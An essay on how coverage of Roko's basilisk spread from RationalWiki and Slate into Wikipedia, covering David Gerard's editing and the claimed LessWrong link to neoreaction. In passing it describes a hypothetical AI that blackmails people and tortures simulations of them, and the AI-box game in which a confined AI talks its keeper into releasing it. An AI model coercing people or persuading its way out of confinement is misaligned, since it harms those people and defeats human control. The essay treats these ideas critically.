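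Auerbach wrote that he worried less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". His example was Yudkowsky's preference for torture over dust specks. Yudkowsky was answering a puzzle about how small harms add up, and his advice for real life was nearly the opposite. In a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", he argued that people should keep to ordinary moral rules even when breaking one seems likely to do more good, because human brains are too good at inventing excuses.

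RationalWiki's editors later quoted Auerbach's sentence about morality in their own article, next to the dust specks. They cited Slate for an opinion, and the dust specks had a separate reference to Yudkowsky's essay, so this wasn't quite citogenesis, in which a wiki's unsupported claim returns to it with a press citation attached. The breakdowns were a better candidate for citogenesis, because they were a factual claim in a publication that Wikipedia's editors could cite.

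### After Slate

The story spread quickly after Slate published it. By 20 July, three days later, Yudkowsky was answering comments about the basilisk on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. On 6 August, Dylan Love of Business Insider wrote about it under a headline warning that just reading about the thought experiment could ruin the reader's life. The warning doesn't show where Love found the story, because Auerbach and the person who posted on MetaFilter had both made the same joke, and anyone who understands the premise can think of it.

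Business Insider concluded, "You better help the robots make the world a better place", because otherwise the robots would kill people for standing in their way. Outer Places, a website about science and science fiction, wrote that Roko claimed everybody should be "working to appease an omnipotent AI". Both articles repeated the mistaken idea that Roko wanted people to obey the threat, an idea that RationalWiki's introduction also encouraged.

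This shared mistake is weaker evidence of borrowing than most. A writer could have picked it up from Slate, and someone who hears about the threat without hearing about CEV will probably make it unaided. If half of the writers who used RationalWiki made the mistake, and 40 percent of the others did too, it would multiply the odds of borrowing by only 1.25. The claim that the AI would kill people seems to be Business Insider's own addition, since Roko and RationalWiki's editors both wrote about punishment and torture. It also makes the argument fail, because Roko's AI would often be dealing with people who had died long before.

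Randall Munroe's webcomic *xkcd* brought the story to another large audience on 21 November 2014. Comic 1450 is about the AI-box experiment, a game Yudkowsky devised in which one player, playing a confined AI, tries to persuade the other to release it. Munroe's AI prefers to stay in its box, and when the characters let it out, it makes them put it back. The basilisk appears only in the text that pops up over the image, where Munroe imagines an AI that torments everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people". Like Slate's subtitle writer, he assumed that such a group existed. He did not explain the argument or name a source.

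In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, LessWrong members immediately guessed that readers would look up the basilisk. One scolded Munroe for making thousands of people do so. Another noted that RationalWiki's page was "pretty solidly on top of google search" and suggested that LessWrong publish a page on what its members actually thought. A third, maxikov, agreed that an official position "buried in comments with long chains of references" could not compete with a well-formatted article, even a misleading one. When Yudkowsky responded to the comic on Reddit by attacking RationalWiki, a moderator there pointed out that Munroe had not mentioned it.

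The moderator was right about the comic, but people who saw an article or a joke about the basilisk could look it up and find RationalWiki, even if the writer had never used the site. LessWrong had no page on the subject until October 2015, 15 months after Slate's article. In the 2016 survey, far more respondents had read Roko's argument on RationalWiki than in news articles or *xkcd*. But the respondents were LessWrong readers and people close to them, who were much more likely than Slate's readers to look for details. Among the general public, more people may well have read about it in news articles or *xkcd* than on RationalWiki.

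The table gives the evidence that each writer borrowed from RationalWiki.

| Date | Writer or outlet | Evidence of borrowing from RationalWiki | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2012 | Tiku, BetaBeat and New York Observer | Order of dates only; she met members herself, and RationalWiki's editors later cited her | Very weak |
| 23 February 2013 | Stross's blog | Timing and a shared comparison with religion, which he had made before; the editors later cited him | Weak |
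| 23 February 2013 | Blog of academic abstracts | Copied text under a heading that names RationalWiki | Conclusive |
| 25 February 2013 | Rough Beast | Nearly identical wording and the same mistake about TDT | Strong |
| 15 June 2014 | MetaFilter | A 34-word sentence in common; commenters discuss the wiki | Very strong |
| 17 July 2014 | Auerbach, Slate | A similar mistake about nightmares, but a different account of the AI and a longer quotation | Moderate at best |
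| 6 August 2014 | Love, Business Insider | A misreading that Slate could also have supplied | Weak |
| By October 2015 | Outer Places | The same misreading | Weak |
| 21 November 2014 | Munroe, *xkcd* | None in the comic, though it sent readers to search engines where RationalWiki ranked first | Very weak |

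## How the basilisk entered Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors could cite Slate on the basilisk, but not RationalWiki. Slate published David Auerbach's article on the basilisk on 17 July 2014, and a day later Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had a section on the subject. David Gerard, a RationalWiki volunteer, also edited Wikipedia.

Gerard had been a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia since 2004, with the power to lock pages and block other users. He has made more than 200,000 edits there and was at times the site's spokesman in Britain. The 2024 profile by tracingwoodgrains is the fullest account of his work on the LessWrong article. It is hostile to Gerard but links to the edits, so readers can check them.

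### The LessWrong article from 2010 to 2018

In 2010 Gerard created a Wikipedia page for LessWrong that only redirected readers to the article on Yudkowsky. He first edited that article in early 2011, adding that Yudkowsky used a Dvorak keyboard and that his Harry Potter fan fiction was "highly popular". In March 2014 Gerard warned LessWrong members who wanted the site to have its own article that having one "is a curse", but a few of them wrote a short one anyway.

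Another administrator, Sandstein, introduced the subject by adding the basilisk section on 18 July, and Gerard started making small changes to it the next day. In a footnote, tracingwoodgrains wonders about the connection between the two men, because Sandstein later tried to get an editor banned for criticizing Gerard's judgment of sources. He admits that people who spend years on the same website will keep running into each other, and he has no evidence that they planned the section together. They hardly needed to plan it, since Slate had just published a long article about LessWrong and anyone who read it might have added the section.

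Wikipedia's neutrality rule also made the section likely. Editors are supposed to cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. If journalists ignore a forum except for one strange episode, that episode will take up much of the forum's article even when every editor is fair. One LessWrong member had a friend who thought everybody on the site was an idiot "because basilisk thing", apparently after reading about it on Wikipedia. The member pointed out that the friend had seen the basilisk as the only topic rather than as one of ten or twenty.

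Gerard made the basilisk more prominent. In 2015 he removed a large block of favorable text because "a Wikipedia article should not read like publicity material". After other editors merged the basilisk into the article's account of the site's history, he gave it a separate section again. He also deleted the list of related articles at the end and later tried to restore it with RationalWiki as the only entry. When a new team redesigned LessWrong in 2018, he removed the mention of the redesign because no reliable source had reported it.

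Wikipedia's rules gave Gerard a reason for most of these changes. Tracingwoodgrains objects that the many small edits, though each defensible, all made LessWrong look worse. That is a fair description of the edits he lists, though he chose which ones to list. He does not identify any false statement about the basilisk that Gerard added to Wikipedia.

### The argument over five years

The longest dispute about the basilisk section was over when the taboo on the subject ended. Gerard wanted to keep a statement from 2015 which implied that the taboo had lasted five years. Other editors removed it, arguing that LessWrong's members had been discussing the basilisk normally before then. The two sides kept undoing each other's changes, which Wikipedia's editors call an edit war. Gerard lost, but he restored the statement six months later.

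Waiting for opponents to lose interest is a poor way to settle a disagreement, and tracingwoodgrains presents the episode as an example of Gerard's bad conduct. But Gerard was right that the ban lasted a little over five years, from July 2010, when Yudkowsky imposed it, to October 2015, when LessWrong lifted it. The other editors were also right that the moderators had become less strict. In November 2014, for example, members argued at length about the basilisk under a post about the webcomic *xkcd*. An accurate sentence would have given the ban's length and added that the moderators had stopped enforcing it consistently. In late 2026, Wikipedia's articles on LessWrong and on the basilisk both gave the length as five years, citing LessWrong's own page.

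### From one person's nightmares to "nervous breakdowns"

By about 2021, Wikipedia's LessWrong article stated that the site had banned discussion of Roko's basilisk because Yudkowsky had said it "caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". He had not said that. The table shows how the claim developed.

| Text | Who was affected | What happened to them | Who was said to have reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
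| Roko's post, July 2010 | One person at the Singularity Institute | "terrible nightmares" | Roko |
| Deletion notice, July 2010 | "at least some readers" | "actual psychological damage" | Yudkowsky |
| New York Observer, July 2012 | "a reader" | "a nervous breakdown" | Rumor |
| RationalWiki, February 2013 | "the more sensitive" members | Nightmares | Nobody |
| Slate, July 2014 | "several LessWrong users" | Nightmares, and "the point of breakdown" | Yudkowsky |
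| Wikipedia's LessWrong article, about 2021 | "some readers" | "nervous breakdowns" | Yudkowsky |

The claim of a breakdown first appears in Nitasha Tiku's Observer article, two years before Auerbach's article in Slate. Tiku introduced it with "rumor has it" and mentioned only one reader. She had met LessWrong's members, so one of them may have told her. Auerbach could have taken the word "breakdown" from her, since RationalWiki's editors had written only about nightmares. His version no longer looked like a rumor, because it involved several people and gave Yudkowsky himself as the source.

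Auerbach said only that people had come close to breaking down, but Wikipedia's editors removed that qualification. They cited Slate and two other sources for their sentence. A LessWrong member who looked up the sources found that one of the other two did not mention the claim and the other called it a rumor.

The sentence was still closer to the truth than its critics on LessWrong thought. One of them called the claim almost entirely fabricated because the only thing like it in the original thread was Roko's remark about one person, but Yudkowsky's deletion notice was about more than one reader. If Wikipedia's editors had written "psychological damage" instead of "nervous breakdowns", they would have reported him accurately. Wikipedia's rules made the notice hard to cite, so they relied on a journalist who had it wrong.

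Another LessWrong member eventually contacted the person they believed Roko had meant, the one with the nightmares, and posted a statement from them. This person had been a visiting fellow at the Institute in 2009 and 2010. Both then and earlier, they had sometimes been anxious about acausal blackmail and about possibly living in a simulation, but not about the basilisk in particular. "None of this amounted to anything I'd consider a 'nervous breakdown'," they wrote. They thought an observer would not have noticed much out of the ordinary, and they had not had the problem for about a decade.

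If the member had found the right person, this statement establishes what happened to that person. It can't show that nobody else was badly upset, and Roko himself plainly was.

The claim also grew after people read it on Wikipedia. The person who pointed the sentence out to LessWrong had never heard of the basilisk before. They wrote that if the sentence was true, it raised unkind questions about the mental health of a "seemingly significant portion" of the community. A member replied that it was funny how one person had become "some" and then a significant portion.

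Wikipedia's editors later expanded a separate article on the basilisk. They probably did much of this work between March and November 2022, since many of the article's references have retrieval dates in that period. The same year, the basilisk appeared in "Did you know", a part of Wikipedia's front page that presents facts from new or recently expanded articles. An early version of the new article's introduction said that Yudkowsky had "reported users who panicked upon reading the theory". This version no longer mentioned breakdowns, but it still claimed that several people had been distressed and that Yudkowsky had reported it.

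### Bensinger's objections

Rob Bensinger, a former Wikipedia administrator who had written LessWrong's 2015 list of misconceptions about the basilisk, thought the LessWrong article broke Wikipedia's rules. He traced the claim about breakdowns to the Observer's rumor, which he thought was a garbled version of Roko's remark about the nightmares.

He was probably right about where the word came from, but he also said that none of the three sources cited for the sentence supported it. Auerbach's Slate article came very close to supporting it, but Auerbach had made a mistake, and an editor who followed Wikipedia's rules would have repeated it.

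Bensinger's complaint about a quotation is harder to judge. Wikipedia's editors had written that Yudkowsky deleted the post because the idea was "a genuinely dangerous thought". The quotation comes from Yudkowsky's 2010 reply, but Bensinger pointed to Yudkowsky's later explanation that he had been worried about similar arguments, not Roko's own.

Bensinger admitted that the 2010 comment was ambiguous and that neither reading was obviously wrong. He worried that readers of the short version could easily go from "Yudkowsky thought the subject was dangerous" to "Yudkowsky thought Roko's basilisk was dangerous", and from there to "Yudkowsky thought Roko was right". The first statement is true and the last is false. He wanted the editors to quote the comment and then report what Yudkowsky said he had meant, without deciding whether to believe him. That would have been better than the quotation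 alone, which is accurate but misleading.

Bensinger also disliked the only passage the editors had quoted about the affair as a whole, Auerbach's warning about people with messianic ambitions and a lot of cash. He did not mind it in a long article with other opinions and some explanation. In a short one, he wrote, it read like part of an op-ed, because newcomers could not tell what messianic ambitions had to do with a forum about reasoning.

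The person who had asked about the breakdowns still wanted evidence strong enough for Wikipedia that Yudkowsky had never said it. One member answered that nobody can cite a person not saying something. LessWrong's administrators might still have had the deleted comment in their database, but Wikipedia's editors could not have cited that either. Bensinger thought that an editor who accepts weak evidence for adding a claim but insists on strong evidence for removing it has misunderstood how Wikipedia works.

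The questioner finally decided the article was accurate enough because of a new post about MIRI and two other organizations. Whatever happened at those organizations was not evidence of what Yudkowsky said in 2010.

### Citogenesis or ordinary amplification

In the LessWrong thread *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama*, a member accused Gerard of writing something negative on RationalWiki and then, when a journalist quoted it, citing the journalist on Wikipedia. By this account, he was in effect quoting himself through a source that seemed independent. This is close to citogenesis, but the claim starts on one wiki and ends up on another.

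The basilisk story partly fits this loop. Gerard worked on both RationalWiki and Wikipedia, and he had been writing about the basilisk on RationalWiki for more than a year when Auerbach covered it in Slate. But the loop depends on Auerbach having taken his facts from RationalWiki, and the evidence that he did is moderate at best. Sandstein, not Gerard, then added the section to Wikipedia.

The claim about breakdowns spread through ordinary amplification. Journalists exaggerated a true report, and Wikipedia's editors exaggerated it slightly more and attached a citation. This was not citogenesis in the strict sense, because the claim did not start on a wiki. Wikipedia's LessWrong article had no basilisk section before Slate's article came out, and the surviving text of RationalWiki's article from 2013 does not mention breakdowns. By then the Observer had already printed the rumor.

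There is a better case that RationalWiki was the source of the smaller claim, that several people had nightmares, because it appeared there before it appeared in Slate, though Auerbach may not have found it there. His version also spread independently of both wikis. Years later, the hostile blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quoted his sentence about the breakdowns directly from Slate.

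In 2022 a member described the process differently in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama*. RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so journalists who looked up LessWrong found the basilisk there and made sure to mention it. "Some people call this Streisand effect, some call it citogenesis," the member wrote. The Streisand effect is distinct from citogenesis. It is the publicity that people create by trying to suppress something, and it explains why so many outsiders wanted to read about a deleted forum post. It does not imply that any of the claims about the post are false. The evidence for it is strong, and LessWrong's critics and members mostly agree that the ban made the basilisk famous.

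RationalWiki's influence on Wikipedia is easier to see in how much attention the basilisk got than in any particular fact. Gerard thought it was a defining moment in LessWrong's history, wrote about it that way on RationalWiki, and then defended its place in the Wikipedia article. The accusation of circular sourcing is more serious for that article's section on neoreaction, where he cited a review of a friend's book that he had helped to research.

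### The 2024 investigation

Tracingwoodgrains published his investigation of Gerard on 10 July 2024. LessWrong readers, who were not a neutral audience, gave it 408 points. He had gone through Wikipedia's revision histories and thousands of Gerard's old comments, and interviewed dozens of people, some off the record.

He wrote that he could not "pretend to be neutral", because he valued the communities Gerard attacked and thought nobody who knew enough to tell the story could be neutral about it. He had attended a conference that the Guardian criticized, and he decided to write after Gerard boasted of having helped with the article. When he asked Gerard for comment, Gerard replied that he couldn't see commenting as "any sort of productive use of my time" and that the public records would do.

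Some of the best evidence comes from Gerard's own earlier writing. On LessWrong he had mocked Wikipedia for treating newspapers as reliable sources, and said anyone who had been quoted in one would "laugh hysterically in horror" at the idea. Years later he was deleting material from Wikipedia in bulk because it lacked a reliable source. If something wasn't in a reliable source, he said, "then the real world didn't care". He may simply have changed his mind, or accepted a rule he thought imperfect. But he was inconsistent about particular sources. On RationalWiki he wrote of the Huffington Post, "The truth is not in them," while on Wikipedia he called it a perfectly normal news organization.

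Gerard defended himself during these disputes. In 2017 he told LessWrong's members that he was one of the site's most vocal critics and that some sources referred back to him, but he said this only showed that he was an expert on the subject. When Wikipedia editors objected that he was as partisan as the people he opposed, he replied that advocating a fringe movement "is not symmetrical with" declining to advocate it. His argument has some merit, since an astronomer who thinks astrology is nonsense can still write a good article about it and may know more than most people about what is wrong with it.

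The argument only works if the critic describes the movement correctly. In the same dispute, Gerard wanted Wikipedia to treat effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, as a fringe theory. He wrote that its members kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an extremely valuable form of charity. Effective altruists do give money to research on AI's dangers, but for reasons that don't depend on the basilisk.

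Tracingwoodgrains exaggerates in the other direction when he writes that the basilisk "meant more to David Gerard than it ever did to any rationalist". It evidently meant a great deal to Roko and to the few people in the 2016 survey who had worried about it for months. He also compares Gerard to a "vindictive ex" of the community. The edit histories show what Gerard changed and when, but they don't establish his motive.

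He later defended the piece's dramatic style on LessWrong, arguing that readers would not sit through decades of obscure internet history unless he gave them a reason to care. He conceded that good storytelling works just as well for false stories as for true ones. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he also published the piece, one reader appreciated the work but thought he had understated LessWrong's links with neoreaction. Another asked why Wikipedia, with its many rules and procedures, had taken so long to deal with one editor.

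### The 2021 ban

Wikipedia's editors eventually acted against Gerard over his edits about Scott Alexander, not over the basilisk. Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer popular among LessWrong's members, announced in June 2020 that the New York Times was planning an article about him that would use his full name. He had kept his surname private for the sake of his patients and his own safety. The next day Gerard began editing Wikipedia's article about Alexander, and he soon became its most active editor. He repeatedly added an obscure academic paper that Alexander had published under his full name.

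The newspaper published its article in February 2021. Gerard wrote elsewhere that he had sent the reporter "SO MUCH material" for it and had encouraged him to use the name. Other editors then argued that Gerard had a conflict of interest. Wikipedia's policy tells people in a significant dispute with someone not to edit that person's biography. Gerard told the editors to "stop casting aspersions" and asked them to show the conflict from his edits on Wikipedia. That was a weak answer, because the policy also covers disputes outside Wikipedia, and tracingwoodgrains notes that Gerard had helped to write it.

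Several editors supported Gerard. One argued that a conflict of this kind had to be two-sided, and another that sanctions should prevent harm, not punish people. The vote seemed to favor him until Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, angrily asked how the community could consider giving him only a warning. The editors then voted to ban Gerard from writing about Scott Alexander on Wikipedia.

The ban shows that other editors did not trust Gerard to write about one person he disliked. It is some evidence about his conduct on related subjects, but the editors did not vote on the basilisk or find that he had written anything false about it. Tracingwoodgrains implies that the ban also ended Gerard's work on the LessWrong article, which he had edited more than anyone else. Editors expanded the separate basilisk article the following year, and Tracingwoodgrains does not accuse Gerard of writing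 any of it.

### The two articles in late 2026

In late 2026 the basilisk was one short section of a much longer LessWrong article. The editors explained Roko's idea that an "otherwise friendly" AI would torture simulations of people who learned of it and did not work towards creating it. They wrote that Yudkowsky saw the post as a potential information hazard and was "concerned it could cause psychological distress to readers". They no longer mentioned breakdowns or Auerbach's warning about messianic ambitions. The article also covered reader surveys, effective altruism, books of selected essays and the 2018 redesign, news of which Gerard had removed. One LessWrong member who had thought the old article horrendous called the newer one "kind of reasonable (though still not great)".

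The separate article on the basilisk improved noticeably during 2026. A copy of *Roko's basilisk* from March can be compared with the later text:

| Subject | March 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's purpose | Not explained | Bensinger's view that Roko was arguing against building such an AI |
| The blackmail | The later agent "is able to" blackmail the earlier one | It is "seemingly able to" |
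| Yudkowsky's objections | The AI would have no reason to punish anyone once it existed | The same, and people also lack the knowledge that acausal blackmail requires |
| Newcomb's paradox | What is in the box depends on what the player does | The contents are fixed before the player chooses |
| Auerbach on the singularity | It brings about "the equivalent of God itself" | "the machine equivalent of God itself" |

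Most of these changes correct mistakes. The most important addition is the sentence about Roko's purpose, which editors added 11 years after Bensinger published his correction. But they did not revise the rest of the article to match. In the section on Pascal's wager, they still write that the basilisk "proposes that a rational person should contribute" to creating the AI.

Other old problems remain. According to the introduction, people later dismissed "reports of panicked users" as exaggerated or inconsequential. But the article no longer explains who made those reports, and its account of the original post mentions only one person with nightmares. The editors still write that Yudkowsky called the basilisk "a genuinely dangerous thought". They also present his objections as part of his first reaction to Roko, but cite a Reddit comment from August 2014 for them.

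Journalists have linked Ziz LaSota's small group of followers to several killings. In March, Wikipedia's editors stated as fact that she believed the basilisk was real. They have since replaced this with a New York Times report that she was preoccupied with it. In the blog post the editors quote, she feared that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the opposite of Roko's argument, in which people were punished for doing too little.

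None of the 32 references in the March copy names RationalWiki. Wikipedia's editors cite Slate ten times and LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* twelve times, more than any other source, even though that page is also a wiki. Their reliance on it probably explains why they describe the AI as "otherwise benevolent", while Auerbach portrayed it as evil. On the same page, LessWrong's editors blame "websites like RationalWiki" for spreading a false explanation of the ban.

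## The claim that LessWrong produced the neoreactionary movement

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic online movement that grew from the writings of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who started blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Klint Finley introduced it to a wide audience in a November 2013 article for TechCrunch, a technology news site. He wrote that neoreactionaries think democracy has done more harm than good and want to bring back monarchy and old-fashioned gender roles. Yarvin wanted small states run like corporations, with a king as chief executive, where residents who disliked their government could only leave. Finley added that the movement's writers were obsessed with the idea that races differ in intelligence for genetic reasons.

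RationalWiki's editors linked the neoreactionary movement to LessWrong. This charge is more serious than anything they wrote about the basilisk, because it implies that LessWrong's members were partly responsible for a far-right movement, not just gullible.

### What critics have claimed

The mildest version of the claim is that neoreactionaries posted on LessWrong. Finley mentioned that they held cryptic conversations about Moldbug on "tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong". He gave LessWrong no more importance than Hacker News, a much larger forum for programmers.

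Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic of both groups, went further in a May 2016 post for Eruditorum Press. She wrote that a significant part of LessWrong had once been openly neoreactionary and that a larger part had been happy to take such ideas seriously.

The March 2021 version of RationalWiki's article on LessWrong makes the strongest form of the claim, saying that neoreactionaries "largely incubated on OB/LW". OB is Overcoming Bias, the blog Yudkowsky used to share with Robin Hanson.

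RationalWiki's *Neoreactionary movement* is more careful. It says the movement started among libertarian technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, especially transhumanists, and that for a long time LessWrong was the only place where people would see its ideas unless they stumbled on a neoreactionary blog. After explaining the shared interest in transhumanism, it adds, "This is why neoreactionaries showed up on LessWrong." People who showed up there must have come from somewhere else, so this account doesn't fit well with the word "incubated".

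### Where Yarvin's ideas came from

LessWrong can't have produced the movement's founding texts, because Yarvin published "A formalist manifesto" on his own blog in April 2007, 22 months before LessWrong opened. The manifesto had first appeared as a guest post on 2Blowhards, a right-wing blog where he used to comment.

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, early enough to have influenced Yarvin, and he did comment there, "extensively" according to RationalWiki and "periodically" according to tracingwoodgrains. But he had been thinking along these lines long before either blog existed. The Baffler's *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis* quotes a message he posted as a student in 1991, in which he wondered whether the Soviet system brought "stronger men to the top" than American politics did. He later described his path to neoreaction, in which Yudkowsky had no part, as a journey from the libertarian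 economist Ludwig von Mises to Thomas Carlyle, a Victorian writer who despised democracy.

Yarvin wrote only one blog post about LessWrong. In it, he called the site "Less Wrongthink" and its members humorless servants of power. Sandifer thought Yarvin rejected Yudkowsky with the passion of a former believer, but Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias are poor evidence that he was ever one.

RationalWiki also claims that the two groups want similar things. It says MIRI's goal "closely resembles the neoreactionary goal" because a single Friendly AI would rule for everyone's good. But the next paragraph describes Yarvin's plan for a world of many small, independent princedoms, which is nearly the opposite. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to consider everyone's wishes, a kind of equality that neoreactionaries reject. The comparison works better for neoreactionaries who simply wanted a wise and absolute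 ruler.

Both groups also received money from Peter Thiel's circle, though a donor can support two projects that have little to do with each other. Thiel donated to the Institute, and one of the first Thiel Fellowships went to the co-founder of Yarvin's software company. Finley listed several such connections in TechCrunch, but said he was not suggesting a conspiracy and did not necessarily think Thiel was a neoreactionary.

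### Michael Anissimov

The best example of a personal connection is Michael Anissimov, who had been the Institute's media director. Anissimov told tracingwoodgrains that he began volunteering there around 2002, at 19, and started reading Yarvin's blog around 2008 or 2009. He did not discuss it with his colleagues because he was afraid that politics would overshadow the Institute's work and alienate his LessWrong friends, whom he described as typical Berkeley liberals.

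He spoke openly about his politics only after the Institute let him go in 2012. He founded a neoreactionary blog called More Right, a play on LessWrong's name. Some LessWrong members linked to it at first, but they backed away as his ideas became more extreme. He had hoped to persuade them, but says he became an outcast and had to find new friends.

This is Anissimov's own account, given about a decade later, and he may have wanted to protect his former colleagues. If it is accurate, he became a neoreactionary while in the community, but he got the ideas from Yarvin's blog and hid them from the people around him. Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias could have led Anissimov to the blog, though there is no evidence that they did. Anissimov's case does show that someone from the Institute became one of the movement's main writers and looked for his first audience among LessWrong's members.

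### How many neoreactionaries there were

Sandifer based her description of LessWrong on the recollections of "numerous people who were active in the community". She did not name them in the post or say how many there were. She discussed the subject at length with David Gerard, so he may be one of them. In 2014 Gerard still acknowledged that he saw only incidental encounters between LessWrong and the neoreactionaries.

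Some LessWrong members remembered it differently. *LW mentioned in influential 2016 Milo article on the Alt-Right* (Miller, 2017) linked to an article that made the same charge, and a member called Vaniver replied that identifying neoreactionaries with LessWrong was "mostly incorrect". Vaniver knew some neoreactionaries who had found each other on the site and then started their own blogs, but attributed this to knowing many more LessWrong members than neoreactionaries. This caution about generalizing from one's friends is fair, but the reply is also direct evidence that at least a few neoreactionaries met on LessWrong.

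The surveys give much lower figures than Sandifer's description suggests. In 2016, 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.9 percent, called themselves neoreactionaries, and members quoted figures of 2 and 3 percent from earlier surveys. According to RationalWiki's editors, many neoreactionaries had by then moved to the comments on Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. But the 2016 survey also covered that blog's readers, so moving there would not have excluded them from the count. The count would not include people who liked some of Yarvin's ideas but didn't call themselves neoreactionaries.

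The small share of LessWrong readers who were neoreactionaries could still have made up a large share of the movement. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander describes neoreaction as "a few hundred very online people" playing at monarchism. If there were 300 of them, and all 28 respondents were sincere members of that group, then nearly one neoreactionary in ten took a survey meant for LessWrong's readers.

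On the same assumption, if all 300 had been American adults, they would have made up roughly one in 800,000 of the adult population. Even if only three of the 28 were serious, neoreactionaries would have been hundreds of times more common among the respondents than among Americans in general. Alexander's figure is rough, and he was an opponent playing the movement down, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far off. Sandifer was right that neoreaction was "disproportionate" on LessWrong, though it is hard to call 1 to 3 percent a "significant chunk".

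### A hearing, and a rejection

Yudkowsky rejected neoreaction publicly and repeatedly, and advised people to block its supporters and delete their comments. RationalWiki's editors report the rejection and cite a LessWrong thread from November 2012 called "Why is Mencius Moldbug so popular on Less Wrong? [Answer: He's not.]" Sandifer wrote in a post for Eruditorum Press that "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary" and offered to correct anything in her book that suggested otherwise.

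Alexander engaged more with the movement's ideas. He wrote a long, sympathetic summary of its philosophy, and in October 2013 he published the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a very long refutation of its factual claims. Finley quoted him on the many rebellions that monarchs used to face, and listed the FAQ first in his suggested reading against neoreaction. RationalWiki's editors also rely on it when they write that the movement's checkable claims are often completely wrong. Sandifer thought the summary was better than the refutation, which she found bogged down in details.

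The middle version of the charge is true of Alexander and at least some other members, who read neoreactionary arguments and answered them at length when most people would have ignored them. It is harder to say whether this helped the movement. Alexander later called the fascination with it a mistake, but mainly because neoreaction "went nowhere". A commenter on Sandifer's post, apparently a blogger active in both circles, estimated that about two thirds of rationalists had blocked him. LessWrong's members also admitted some closeness. LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* calls neoreaction "notoriously adjacent" to the community and names RationalWiki among the critics who associate the two.

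RationalWiki's editors blame LessWrong's rule against discussing politics for letting neoreactionaries in, while some of LessWrong's defenders say it prevented any serious debate about neoreactionary ideas. Both could be right, since such a rule discourages rebuttals as well as advocacy. But the rule can't have worked very well, because members sometimes discussed race and IQ, and Gerard stopped going to meetups after somebody raised the subject at one.

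### From RationalWiki to Wikipedia

Gerard began working on RationalWiki's article on neoreaction in early 2014. According to tracingwoodgrains, one of his first edits added references to LessWrong and to Anissimov's job at the Institute. He couldn't cite that article on Wikipedia.

Sandifer and Gerard were old friends who had edited Wikipedia together for years. Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* is a self-published collection of six essays, with a title essay about Yudkowsky, Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land. She thanks Gerard in the acknowledgments for pointing her to the sources she needed, and she cites RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. When Gerard advertised the book's fundraising campaign in May 2016, he said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity".

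For years, Wikipedia's LessWrong article had contained only one sentence about neoreaction, which said that articles about online monarchists and neoreactionaries had mentioned the site. In 2016 Gerard stopped another editor from removing the reference to neoreaction. The same editor then tried to put it in context by listing topics that members discussed more often. Gerard asked for reliable sources on those topics and argued that outsiders knew LessWrong for only two things, one of them neoreaction.

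When someone objected that neoreaction was not popular on the site, Gerard added a survey showing that fewer than 2 percent of members identified with it. But he later questioned the survey several times, and deleted it when he gave neoreaction its own section.

Gerard had meanwhile added an essay by Adam Riggio about Sandifer's book. He also used it in a footnote to replace another source for Yudkowsky's dislike of reactionaries. The footnote now described Yudkowsky as having many reactionary fans "despite finding their racist politics disgusting". The essay still supported the point that Yudkowsky rejected reactionary politics, but it put his reactionary fans first. Tracingwoodgrains calls Riggio a friend of Gerard and Sandifer in one place and a "friend-of-a-friend" in another, so it is unclear how well Gerard knew him.

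Gerard had helped with Sandifer's book, and then cited Riggio's essay about it on Wikipedia as though the essay were an outside source, so readers would not have known about his help. The essay added less independent support than it seemed to, because part of the research behind the book was Gerard's own. His help doesn't make the claim false, and authors often consult people who know a subject well. RationalWiki's editors created another circular reference when they cited the book three times in their article on neoreaction, though they cited it for general remarks about the movement and not for its connection with LessWrong.

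### Breitbart and the Frankfurter Allgemeine

Gerard also cited two articles that came closer to the strongest version of the charge. In March 2016 Milo Yiannopoulos and Allum Bokhari published a friendly guide to the far right on Breitbart, a right-wing American news site. They wrote that neoreactionaries had emerged by accident from debates on LessWrong. About a year later, an article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine, a major German newspaper, made the same connection.

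Tracingwoodgrains thinks both came from Gerard's writing, but says he is guessing. Yiannopoulos told him he didn't remember the context, and Bokhari did not reply. The German editors said that two editors and a proofreader had checked their article, but its notes no longer existed and they could not reconstruct how it was written.

The guess is possible but weak by the tests for borrowing used on the basilisk coverage. Breitbart's writers made a mistake about the movement's origin that resembles RationalWiki's, but they could have heard it from neoreactionaries who had met on LessWrong and remembered the movement as starting there. They can't have taken it from Sandifer's finished book, which came out later. The German article appeared after Breitbart's, so its author could have used Breitbart's article instead of anything by Gerard.

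| Possible route | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gerard and RationalWiki to Sandifer's book | Her acknowledgments, her citation of the basilisk article and Gerard's own description of his help | Documented |
| Sandifer's book to Riggio's essay | The essay is about the book | Documented |
| Riggio's essay to Wikipedia | Gerard's edit | Documented |
| RationalWiki to Breitbart | A similar mistake about the movement's origin | Tracingwoodgrains's guess |
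| Gerard's articles to the Frankfurter Allgemeine | The same connection with LessWrong | Tracingwoodgrains's guess |

### The 2019 dispute

In 2019 several Wikipedia editors questioned the section on neoreaction. One asked whether the article needed it, and Gerard answered by asking what the reliable sources said. An editor named PDVk then deleted the section. Gerard called PDVk a fringe theorist and asked for help on Wikipedia's noticeboard for disputes about fringe theories.

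PDVk argued that all the section's sources had taken their content from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or, less often, from RationalWiki. PDVk wrote that repeating a claim until respectable publications print it does not make it true. Gerard asked for proof and accused PDVk of inventing a conspiracy to get rid of sources he disliked, and the section stayed in the article.
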